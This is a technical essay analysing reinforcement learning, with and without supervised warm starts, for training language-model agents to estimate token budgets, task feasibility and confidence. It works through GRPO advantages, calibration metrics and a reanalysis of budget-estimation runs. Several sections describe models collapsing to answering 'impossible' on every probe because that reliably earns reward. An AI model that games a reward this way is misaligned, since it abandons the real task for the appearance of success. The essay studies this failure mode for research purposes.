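# Reinforcement learning with and without a supervised warm start when language-model agents learn to estimate

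## Estimation tasks, the two kinds of training, and what collapse means

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns, taking actions and reading the results. Developers can train such a model to estimate how many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it needs to finish a task, whether it can still succeed, or how likely its answer is to be right. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good estimates prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own estimates and rewards the better ones. Developers often run SFT before RL, and the SFT round is then called a warm start.

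The question is whether RL needs that warm start to teach a model to estimate. In one documented case it apparently did. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL alone to train a model to estimate its remaining token budget, and the model either answered "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format. But RL alone does not always lead to collapse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) started RL from a base model with no SFT, and the model's stated confidences closely matched its accuracy.

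### Three things to estimate

Suppose an agent is solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. After two turns it has used 1,400. A probe is a question put to the model at some point in a recorded attempt. Here the question is how many more tokens the agent will need, and the model answers with an interval, [900, 1100]. The true number, say 1,000, can be read from the rest of the recording.

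Lin and colleagues score such an answer by multiplying its coverage by its tightness. Coverage is 1 if the interval contains the true figure and 0 otherwise, so its average over many probes is the share of intervals that contain the true figure. Tightness is 1 minus the ratio of the interval's width to the true figure, with a minimum of 0. If the true figure is 1000, the interval [900, 1100] scores 1 − 200/1000 = 0.8. An interval as wide as the true figure scores 0, even if it contains that figure.

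Feasibility is a yes-or-no judgement. A Sokoban player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck, and a model that reads such a position in the record should answer "impossible". Lin and colleagues ask for this judgement in the same probe and count any interval as a "yes". The correct answer depends on whether the recorded attempt went on to succeed, so a puzzle that a weaker agent failed is labelled "impossible" even if a better agent would have finished it.

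A model expresses confidence as a probability. For example, it answers a trivia question and writes 0.7 after it, meaning a 70% chance of being right. Researchers call this verbalized confidence because the model writes the number as part of its answer. For this task, the record contains only a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, not the probability, so nobody can tell from a single answer whether 0.7 was correct. One has to collect many answers marked 0.7 and check whether about 70% of them are right.

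### One prompt under both kinds of training

In the earlier Sokoban probe, the agent has used 1,400 of its 2,500 tokens and will actually use 1,000 more. Before training, the model has some probability of writing each possible answer to this prompt. When RL researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over answers, they call it a policy.

Under SFT, a developer first builds a target answer from the recording, such as [900, 1100]. The training program then computes the probability the model gives each token of the target, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the target more probable. *RLSR* (2025) gives the usual loss, −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of target y given prompt x. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability is one half and about 9.2 if it is one in ten thousand, so it is largest for the answers the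 model is least likely to write. SFT works even if the model has never written the target itself.

In RL, the training program samples several answers from the model instead of giving it a target to copy. A rule scores each answer against the recording, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. A rollout is one sampled answer or one complete attempt at a task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the RL method used in most of this work, writes SFT and RL as the same kind of update, except that in RL the answers come from the model instead of a dataset, and the reward sets each answer's weight, which is always 1 in SFT.

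This difference in where the answers come from matters a great deal for a warm start. Suppose the model writes a usable interval once in ten thousand tries. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which is a large number, but even at that size only about one group in 157 would contain a usable interval. In the other groups, RL has no good answer to reinforce. It can still make bad answers less likely, but nothing steers the probability it removes towards the right format or number.

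Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes RL as a local improvement procedure that changes behaviour in states the current model already visits. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) mostly supports this view, but adds that RL can sometimes extend a model's range, most clearly when something guides the sampling. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) treats the limit as a matter of degree. It counts an answer as within the base model's reach if the answer's probability shrinks no faster than polynomially as answers get longer. "Never samples" is therefore best read as "samples too rarely to affect the training run".

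### The advantage, worked once

The method from *DeepSeekMath* is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean R) / (std R + ε)

R_i is the reward of answer i, the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, one with a negative advantage less probable, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Here are four sampled answers to the Sokoban probe, with the coverage-times-tightness score as the reward:

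| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| [900, 1100] | 0.8 | +0.5 | +1.51 |
| [700, 1300] | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| [600, 950] | 0 | −0.3 | −0.90 |
| impossible | 0 | −0.3 | −0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The wide interval [700, 1300] gets a small push up only because the other answers scored lower on average. It would have been pushed down if the other three had been tighter intervals that also contained the true value. The interval [600, 950] misses by 50 tokens and gets the same push down as "impossible".

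Dividing by the standard deviation is called group normalisation. It puts easy and hard prompts on one scale, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it makes probability estimates overconfident when outcomes are partly random.

Now suppose all four samples had been "impossible". The rewards are all 0, so each equals the group mean and each advantage is 0. Four intervals that all scored 0.8 would also have advantages of 0, so the model cannot learn from rewards, however high, unless they differ within the group. *ExTra* (2026) proves that whenever all the rewards in a group are equal, the reward-driven part of the GRPO update vanishes. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts that produce such groups zero-variance prompts.

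Two more quantities appear in nearly every such experiment. A KL penalty grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before RL. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's answers are. It is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally likely.

### Scoring a stated probability

The most common score for verbalized confidence is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

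If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better. The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking scores lack it, such as the plain distance |q − a|. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average distance of 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.30, so a model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate.

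To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and six are right, its gap is 0.3.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that a tie counts as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

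A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right and writes 0.6 after every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. One estimator gave 0.5 to everything and scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another gave each question its true chance of being answered correctly and scored 0.01, 0.17 and 0.83 on the same measures. The useless estimator therefore scores slightly better on ECE. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, which is one reason to prefer it as a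 reward.

Near-constant confidence seems to occur in real models too. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several passages, and rewarded it for correctness alone. It reached 63% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get those figures if it stated a confidence of 1.0 after every answer.

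### Four failures that share a name

Papers use "collapse" loosely, and the outcomes they put under it call for different remedies.

The most obvious form of collapse is a constant answer, where the model writes the same thing for every prompt, as in the budget runs that ended in "impossible" for every probe. Another is invalid output, which does not fit the required format, such as a single number in place of an interval. In both cases the model no longer does the task as set, and the term "collapse" is best reserved for these two.

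Concentration is milder. The model still gives different answers to different prompts, but draws them from a handful of values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also call this collapse and measure it by the effective number of values, 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers that use each value. If half of all answers are 0.9, a quarter are 0.95 and a quarter are 1.0, the effective number is about 2.7. In their tests, the effective number stayed in single digits after ordinary RL and after two kinds of RL that reward calibration. It was already low in the untrained base model, so RL is unlikely to have caused the concentration.

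A model can give good estimates using only a few values. If it wrote 0.9 after every right answer and 0.6 after every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1. Using few values is harmful when right and wrong answers share the same ones, as Fan and colleagues found. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) saw the consequence during training, when ECE fell but AUROC did not improve.

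In a stall, the model does not change. It may be writing varied, well-formed intervals, but if they all miss, they all earn zero and no advantage arises. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook of failed training runs, gives separate chapters to "advantage collapse", a name that fits this loss of signal, and "entropy collapse", which refers to a loss of variety in what the model writes. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma first checks the variance of rewards within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the reward for correct format. Entropy helps distinguish the two cases, because it can stay high in a stall but is close to zero once a model always gives the same answer.

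The usual remedies for lost variety are an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that they can make training unstable or limit the reward. They also do little when training stalls with answers that are already varied.

A model that has collapsed to "impossible" also stalls, because every answer in a group receives the same reward and GRPO then has nothing to learn from. A stall can also affect only part of what a model is learning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports runs in which a small model's average confidence settled near 0.1 and hardly moved for hundreds of steps, while its accuracy kept rising. This probably happened because the prompt specified a confidence scale from 0 to 100, but the model answered as if the scale ran from 0 to 10. Right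 and wrong answers still received different rewards, so the model kept learning to answer. But if every answer in a group has the same confidence, the group provides no evidence that a different confidence would have received a higher reward.

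## The budget-estimation experiment in which reinforcement learning alone collapsed

Most of the paper by Lin and colleagues is about how well existing models estimate their budgets. The training runs, including the ones that collapsed, take up a few paragraphs and one large table in an appendix. Lin and colleagues summarize these runs by saying that RL without SFT collapses, which is true of the runs they count as valid. But several rows of the table fit poorly with their explanation, and some runs with a warm start failed in much the same way.

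### Recording an attempt and asking about its beginning

The method has two stages. First, an agent works through a task with no budget limit, and the program logs its actions, the tokens each turn used and whether it succeeded. Then, for every turn except the last, the program replays the log only up to that turn, adds a summary of the tokens used so far, and gives a model the probe, which the model answers with an interval or with "impossible".

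In the paper's example, an agent has 1,400 tokens to find out which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. It searches for the author (420 tokens), searches for Tolkien's education (390) and answers (180). After the first turn, the agent has 570 tokens' worth of work left. The interval [450, 700] contains that figure and has a tightness of 1 − 250/570, or about 0.56. After the second turn, 180 tokens' worth of work is left. The interval [120, 250] contains that figure and is about half as wide as the first, but its tightness is only 0.28. Tightness is relative to the work left, so a given width lowers it more near the end of an attempt.

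Lin and colleagues asked for estimates while replaying the agent's work, rather than while the agent was working, because answering uses tokens that would be mixed in with those used for the task. An estimate made during a replay can't affect what the agent does next, so the method measures forecasting but not self-control.

They applied it to four tasks. Sokoban had a limit of 2,500 tokens, and Search-R1, in which the agent answers questions by searching for documents, had a limit of 3,500. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes reported bugs in real software. Warehouse is a simulated supply business, built on a real distributor's sales data, in which the model must forecast money, time and storage space instead of tokens. Warehouse has no natural success or failure, so they paired each recorded run with a cash target and resource limits, set so that half the runs would meet them.

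### How existing models did without training

The test covered five models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their estimates were too optimistic, and when an interval missed, the attempt had usually needed more budget than predicted. The models were also slow to predict failure. On attempts that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

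The model that performed best on a task was not always the best at forecasting it. Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8%), but its intervals contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. The forecasts were still useful for stopping failed attempts early. Ending an attempt at the model's first "impossible" estimate would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Warehouse accounts for much of the variation between models. GPT-5.2 had the highest saving, and 176 of the 183 times it wrongly gave up on a successful attempt were in Warehouse.

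The optimism may not hold for newer models or other quantities. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to predict how long tasks would take them, and the forecasts were mostly too high. That experiment measured minutes instead of tokens and used different tasks, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it makes optimism harder to treat as a fixed trait of language models.

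### Training a small model on a small puzzle

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so "RL alone" here means only that it had no SFT on budget estimation. The puzzle was a 6×6 Sokoban grid with one box, which is easier than the 8×8 grids with two boxes that the five larger models faced in the main test.

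Each recorded attempt was probed before the first move and after every turn. If the attempt succeeded within 2,500 tokens, the correct answer was an interval around the number of tokens remaining, counting both the agent's output and the puzzle's. Otherwise, the correct answer was "impossible". The SFT set had 794 probes with their answers, and the test set had 380, split evenly between intervals and "impossible".

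The question in the prompt is whether "you" can finish, but the model may have been predicting another model's budget use. The training code that Lin and colleagues released has separate settings for the model that plays the puzzle and the model that learns to estimate, and the example command uses Qwen3-8B as the player and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the learner.

The recording gives only one true number, so the width of the target intervals for SFT had to be chosen. Three of the six versions tested extended the interval by 10%, 30% or 50% of the true figure on either side, and the other three extended it by 100, 500 or 1,000 tokens. If 1,000 tokens remained, the ±30% target was [700, 1300] and the ±100 target was [900, 1100]. The model trained on each version for five epochs, or passes through the data, and copies were saved after the second, third and fifth.

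RL used GRPO with 16 sampled answers per prompt, again for five epochs. There was no entropy bonus, but a KL penalty held the model near its starting point. The reward depended on what the recorded attempt had done:

- If the attempt failed, the answer "impossible" earned 0.2 and anything else earned 0.
- If it succeeded, an interval that contained the true remainder earned 1.8 times its tightness. Everything else earned 0, including "impossible", a single number or an interval that missed.

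A model that answered every test probe perfectly would average 1.0, with a reward of 1.8 on half of the probes and 0.2 on the other half. A model that always answered "impossible" would average 0.1. Lin and colleagues chose the unequal weights to discourage that policy.

### What the runs produced

The main results are below. Accuracy is the share of probes where the model correctly judged whether the attempt would succeed. Coverage is out of the 190 finishable probes. Median error is the distance from the interval's midpoint to the true figure, as a share of the true figure.

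| Run | Accuracy | Coverage | Median error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.5% | 10.5% | 65.5% | 0.021 |
| RL only | 50.0% | 0% | – | 0.100 |
| RL only, with written reasoning | 50.0% | 0% | – | 0.100 |
| RL only, faulty run | 90.5% | 0% | – | 0.088 |
| SFT ±10% | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45.1% | 0.277 |
| SFT ±10%, then RL | 89.2% | 27.9% | 38.9% | 0.289 |
| SFT ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 53.9% | 0.210 |
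| SFT ±30%, then RL | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28.2% | 0.264 |
| SFT ±100 tokens | 90.5% | 52.6% | 42.9% | 0.095 |
| SFT ±100 tokens, then RL | 90.3% | 13.2% | 177.6% | 0.126 |
| SFT ±1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 169.5% | 0.087 |

In both valid runs without a warm start, the model ended up answering "impossible" to all 380 probes, which is right half the time and earns exactly 0.100. Letting the model write out some reasoning first made no difference.

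SFT alone brought accuracy to about 90% at every target width. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the model could already judge feasibility and only needed the right format. That could explain the jump from 25.5% to 90%, but so could the model learning something new from the 794 labelled examples, perhaps something as crude as "long attempts tend to fail".

The effect of RL after SFT depended heavily on the starting point. Starting from the ±30% model, RL raised the number of finishable probes whose intervals contained the true figure from 71 to 89 out of 190, and it nearly halved the median error. The rewards imply that the intervals containing the true figure narrowed only slightly, from an average of about 63% of that figure to 58%, so most of the gain seems to have come from placing the intervals better. The worst tenth of estimates did not improve and were still off by 88% or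 more.

Starting from the ±10% model, RL gained three probes. On the score that RL was maximising, the ±10% model reached 0.277 without any RL, while the ±30% model reached only 0.264 after RL. Choosing a narrower SFT target therefore raised this score slightly more than adding RL did. The best run scored 0.012 higher than the ±10% model without RL.

The paper's abstract reports that coverage reaches at most 47% after SFT and RL. One run achieved that figure with moderately useful interval widths. Higher coverage was possible with wider intervals. The ±1,000 model reached 89.5% with SFT alone, but its intervals were so wide that they earned almost no reward. A coverage figure therefore means little without the interval width.

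The paper defines ±10% in two ways. The note under its table describes an interval whose whole width is 10% of the true figure, while the appendix gives 10% as the distance to either side. The rewards show that the appendix is correct. By its definition, the interval is 20% wide, so a hit earns 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44. With 26.3% coverage on half the probes, hits contribute 0.189. Correct "impossible" answers add 0.087, for a total of 0.276, close to the table's 0.277. The note's definition would give about 0.300.

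### Was the format what the model lacked?

According to Lin and colleagues, RL alone collapsed because the model couldn't discover the answer format from such a sparse reward, whereas SFT shows it that format.

The untrained model's results don't fit this very well. It wrote valid intervals containing the true figure on 20 of the 190 finishable probes. Those intervals accounted for about 0.016 of its total reward of 0.021, and the rest came from correct "impossible" answers. If every sampled answer to a finishable probe had the same 10.5% chance of a hit, about five in six groups of 16 would have contained at least one. The real share would be lower, because the hits probably clustered on the easier probes, but the model was still far from never producing a usable answer. RL seems to have removed a behaviour that the model started with and that earned most of its reward.

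This suggests that incentives explain the collapse. Answering "impossible" receives a reward of 0.2 on every failed attempt and takes no skill, whereas most of the untrained model's intervals received none. Moving from 0.021 to 0.100 is nearly a fivefold improvement in reward, the only measure used in training. SFT may well have helped by making good intervals common enough to compete with "impossible", rather than by introducing them.

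Lin and colleagues say in the main text that RL without a warm start either answers "impossible" every time or exploits the reward with invalid formats. In the table, only the faulty run could be an example of the second behavior. They say this run learned to write single numbers instead of intervals, but they also list it as invalid because of a bug.

The reward stated in the paper, though, gives no credit for a single number. The run answered "impossible" on 87.9% of the failed attempts, which accounts for its whole reward (0.5 × 0.879 × 0.2 = 0.088). Always answering "impossible" would have scored higher, so the model was not exploiting the stated reward.

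This could have happened in at least two ways. The bug may have been in the reward, so that training rewarded single numbers and only testing used the correct rule. Or it may have happened by accident under the correct rule. On a finishable probe, a single number and "impossible" both earn 0, so the reward doesn't push the model from one to the other, and the model may have kept writing numbers there while it learned to answer "impossible" elsewhere.

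Either way, this run reached 90.5% accuracy on feasibility without any SFT, about the same as the warm-started models. It gave a number for 93.2% of the finishable probes and "impossible" for most of the rest. If the first explanation is right, a different reward was enough to prevent the collapse into a single answer, though not to produce intervals. One faulty run can't establish that, but it is the only run without a warm start that learned to tell finishable attempts from failed ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge its high accuracy but still conclude that SFT has to come before RL, because the run produced no valid intervals.

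### Warm starts that did not prevent failure

RL from the ±100 model is the clearest failure in the main table. Coverage fell from 100 of the 190 finishable probes to 25, and the median error rose from 43% to 178%. The reward still rose, from 0.095 to 0.126, even though the estimates had become less useful. Before RL, the model's hits had contributed only about 0.011 to the reward in total. An interval 200 tokens wide has zero tightness when 200 or fewer tokens remain, which suggests that most of the hits came when an attempt was that close to finishing. SFT had taught the model to give intervals that earned little reward, and RL replaced them with fewer, tighter hits.

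Lin and colleagues also ran SFT followed by GRPO on other tasks and other models:

| Task and model | Reward before | Reward after | Valid format | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.555 | 100% | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 0.258 | 100% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Sokoban, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.006 | 0.155 | 100% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.002 | 0.143 | 88.5% | 73.0% | 0% |
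| SWE-bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.058 | 52.8% | 28.9% | 0% |

The reward rose in all five cases, but the models learned to write useful intervals only on Warehouse and Search-R1. In the other three cases, no interval contained the true figure. The median error on Search-R1 was 8.8%, far lower than any on Sokoban.

Those three look even worse given where their reward came from. If these runs used the same rule, a correct "impossible" earned 0.2. Llama's intervals earned nothing, so its reward of 0.155 must have come from correct "impossible" answers on about 77.5% of all probes. Its total accuracy was 78.8%, so it correctly predicted success on only about 1% of probes, and a model that always answered "impossible" would have done about as well. By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B correctly answered "impossible" on 71.5% of probes, and its total accuracy was 73.0%.

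The match is almost exact on SWE-bench, where a reward of 0.058 corresponds to correct "impossible" answers on 29% of probes and accuracy was 28.9%. The model produced no interval for any finishable probe, and nearly half of its answers were in an invalid format. Lin and colleagues attribute these two kinds of failure to leaving out the warm start, but this model had one. They don't give separate results for the SFT stage of these runs, so the fault could lie in the SFT, the RL or both.

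They also tested whether the training carried over to another task by running the two Sokoban-trained models on Search-R1 and the Search-R1 model on Sokoban. They report that the models kept between 17% and 36% of their original reward, and that between 84% and 88% of answers were still in a valid format. They conclude that format transfers and that estimation is mostly specific to the task. The claim about format seems right, but the claim about estimation is harder to judge from these numbers, because the percentages divide a reward on one task by a reward on another, and the two test sets may contain different shares of failed attempts. The two Sokoban models also had little skill at intervals to carry over. One of them, Qwen3-4B, covered 10.5% of the finishable probes on Search-R1 after covering none on Sokoban.

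### How much one puzzle can show

The comparison between RL with and without a warm start covers one 7B model, one small puzzle and three runs without SFT, two of which the authors consider valid. They don't report repeating any run with a different random seed. This may not matter much for the collapse, since both valid runs went from some correct intervals to none, which is unlikely to be chance. It matters more for the gain from RL after SFT, where the best case is 18 extra probes in a single run, and the 190 finishable probes include several from the same attempts.

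The experiment also varied only the warm start. No run without one used an entropy bonus, a reward for a valid format or partial credit for an interval that just missed. The results show that SFT was enough to avoid the collapse on this puzzle, but not that it was the only way. Lin and colleagues list more model sizes and environments as future work.

Later versions have not added to this evidence. A slightly revised text by Lin and colleagues has the same training table and reward. It corrects one claim about untrained models: optimistic misses outnumbered cautious ones at every stage of the attempt in 17 of the 20 pairings of model and task, not in all 20 as in the first version. The project's web page, *Are LLM Agents Budget-Aware?* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), still gives the figure as 20. ICML lists the same work under another title, *Towards Budget-Aware Agents* (2026), which should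 not count as a second experiment. The code and data are public, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the runs that had no warm start.

The closest follow-up kept the warm start and changed the reward. In *DeltaTTG*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B models to predict the number of tokens left in an attempt, using recordings from many different agents. They ran SFT first, to teach the format and a rough mapping from recordings to estimates, and then GRPO. Their models give a single number instead of an interval, and a close guess gets partial credit. If 1,000 tokens remain, for example, a guess of 900 scores 0.92 out of 1. A wrong judgement about success, or an invalid answer, loses 1 point. A model that always answers "impossible" therefore loses a point on every attempt that succeeded, whereas Lin and colleagues' reward would have given it zero.

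The estimates were good enough to help train other agents. Ye and colleagues used them to decide which steps of an attempt should get more credit, and this raised average scores on three groups of tasks by 5.7 points over plain GRPO for one agent and 7.2 for another. But the SFT stage and the more forgiving reward were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them kept the training from collapsing.

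## Why a sparse reward pushes the model to one answer

Lin and colleagues gave a reward of up to 1.8 for a good interval and only 0.2 for a correct "impossible", yet without a warm start, the model answered "impossible" on every probe by the end of both valid runs. Some arithmetic on their reward rule and results table helps explain why, though they don't report these calculations.

### How good the intervals have to be

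In both training and testing, half of the probes come from attempts that succeeded, so a model that always answers "impossible" gets an average reward of 0.1. A model that always gives an interval gets zero on probes from failed attempts and an average of 1.8q on probes from successful ones, where q is the mean of coverage times tightness. Its overall average is 0.9q, which is higher than 0.1 only if q is above 0.111.

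That threshold is low. Intervals half as wide as the true figure would exceed it if they contained that figure 23% of the time. But the untrained model was well below it. Its intervals contributed about 0.016 to its reward, which gives a q of about 0.018. After five epochs of SFT on ±10% targets, q was about 0.21.

The threshold for q also depends on the share of probes that are finishable. If only a quarter were, q would have to exceed 0.333, and if three quarters were, it would have to exceed only 0.037. Recordings of a weak agent contain fewer finishable probes, so they strengthen the incentive to answer "impossible" unless the developer rebalances them. Lin and colleagues rebalanced theirs by duplicating finishable probes.

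### Telling finishable probes from failed ones

The two models compared so far treat every probe alike. A model that can tell the probes apart can answer "impossible" on some and give intervals on others. Let m be the share of failed probes on which it does not answer "impossible". Its average reward is 0.1(1 − m) + 0.9q, which exceeds 0.1 whenever q is above m/9, so any q above zero is enough if m is zero.

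The table applies this to the starting points from which Lin and colleagues ran RL:

| Model before RL | m | q | q needed | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.106 | "impossible" on every probe |
| SFT ±10%, 5 epochs | 0.13 | 0.211 | 0.015 | q of 0.223 |
| SFT ±30%, 5 epochs | 0.13 | 0.137 | 0.015 | q of 0.196 |
| SFT ±100 tokens, 3 epochs | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.018 | q of 0.044 |

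By this measure, the ±100 model's intervals were slightly worse than the untrained model's before RL, and its total reward of 0.095 was below the 0.100 available for answering "impossible" every time. RL didn't collapse this model into one answer, even though comparing the totals would predict that it would end up at "impossible" as well. After RL it still judged 93.7% of the finishable probes to be finishable, and its q more than tripled, although its coverage fell badly.

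So poor intervals can't be the whole explanation. The ±100 model also judged feasibility correctly far more often than the untrained model, 90.5% of the time against 25.5%. This affects training because GRPO compares answers to the same probe, and the recording determines which of those answers can get a reward. "Impossible" always gets 0 on a finishable probe, so it never has a positive advantage there, but on a failed probe it is the only answer that can have one.

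Collapse therefore requires updates on failed probes to make "impossible" more likely on finishable probes too. This spillover will happen if the model responds to both kinds of probe in much the same way. It probably also favours "impossible" over intervals, because every success on a failed probe reinforces the same word, whereas an interval that is right for one finishable probe is usually wrong for the next. That could explain how "impossible" became the model's one answer even though the untrained model's intervals were right on 10.5% of finishable probes and it answered "impossible" on only 4.7% of failed ones.

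The warm start may thus have mattered as much for teaching the model to tell the probes apart as for teaching it the format. The faulty run that wrote single numbers is consistent with this, since that model learned to distinguish the probes and did not end up answering "impossible" to all of them. Separating the two explanations would require one warm start that taught only the format and another that taught only the feasibility judgement, but Lin and colleagues ran neither.

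### Why the model stays there

Once the model answers "impossible" in every sample, all 16 answers to a probe get the same reward, 0.2 if the probe failed and 0 if it was finishable, so every advantage is zero. A perfect model would earn ten times as much on average, but GRPO compares only the answers the model gives, so that higher reward has no effect on training.

Only the KL penalty still acts on the model, pulling it back towards its starting point. Lin and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.05 or 0.1 in the runs they report. These values are 50 and 100 times the default of 0.001 given in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), the documentation for verl, a widely used RL training library. The penalty did not rescue either valid run. This is not very surprising, since it pulls the model towards the untrained model's answers, most of which received no reward.

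One qualification is that the tests used a temperature of zero, which means the model always wrote its most probable token. An "impossible" on all 380 test probes doesn't prove that every answer sampled in training was the same. A few intervals may still have turned up, so it is worth working out what GRPO does with a stray interval among 15 answers of "impossible":

| The stray interval | Its reward | Reward of the other 15 | Advantage without group normalisation | Advantage with it |
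|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a failed probe | 0 | 0.2 | −0.19 | −3.75 |
| On a finishable probe, misses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On a finishable probe, hits with tightness 0.2 | 0.36 | 0 | +0.34 | +3.75 |
| On a finishable probe, exactly right | 1.8 | 0 | +1.69 | +3.75 |

Suppose that stray intervals are equally common on failed and finishable probes, and that an update from one probe carries over fully to the others. Without normalisation, each interval on a failed probe contributes −0.1875, and each one on a finishable probe contributes, on average, 1.6875 times its coverage times tightness. These balance when coverage times tightness averages 0.111, the same threshold as before. Below that threshold, stray intervals become even rarer and the model goes back to answering "impossible".

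With normalisation, a lone hit gains exactly as much as an interval on a failed probe loses. Under the same assumptions, intervals could recover only if they never missed. If the model discriminated better, so that stray intervals were ten times as common on finishable probes as on failed ones, a hit rate just above 10% would be enough.

### What happens to the reward weights

Besides capping the advantage of a lone hit, group normalisation cancels the effect of the nine-to-one weighting between the two sorts of probe on training. Each group contains answers to a single probe, so it never mixes the 0.2 reward for "impossible" with the 1.8 reward for intervals. Multiplying every reward in a group by nine also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by nine, so the advantages stay the same. With normalisation on, the weighting therefore affects only the average reward that the developer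 sees afterwards. Tightness still matters within a group that contains several hits, because tighter intervals receive larger rewards than wider ones.

Neither the paper nor the README for the code that Lin and colleagues released states which setting the runs used. The README describes the code as built on verl and on RAGEN, a framework for training agents. According to RAGEN's *Configuration Files*, RAGEN's base configuration inherits verl's trainer settings. In verl, the GRPO function applies group normalisation unless the user switches it off. (The function divides by 15 rather than 16 when it computes the standard deviation, which is why the table above shows 3.75 and not 3.87.)

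Normalisation was therefore probably on, although a training script could have overridden the default. If it was on, the weighting that Lin and colleagues intended to protect against collapse gave no protection. Repeating the run without the division would be a simple test. The weights would then have an effect, but they might not prevent the collapse, because the untrained model's q was only a sixth of what it needed to be.

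Developers still have reasons to normalise. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the GRPO gradient as the ordinary RL gradient divided by √(P(1 − P)), where P is the chance of success on a prompt. This doubles the gradient when P is one in two and multiplies it by about ten when P is one in a hundred, so normalisation strengthens learning from rare successes. But it can do this only in groups that contain a success, and when P is one in a hundred, only about 15% of groups of 16 do.

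### A bound on what the gradient can do

Before GRPO existed, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that ordinary RL runs into difficulty even when the rewards for a prompt are not all equal but merely close together. For a prompt x, let V(x) be the model's expected reward and STD(x) the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model might give. Then

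‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x) · STD(x)^(2/3)

∇V(x) is the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, and the bars denote its size. L is the length of the answer in tokens. The factor γ(x) measures how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to a change in its parameters. If the standard deviation falls to a thousandth of what it was, the bound falls to a hundredth.

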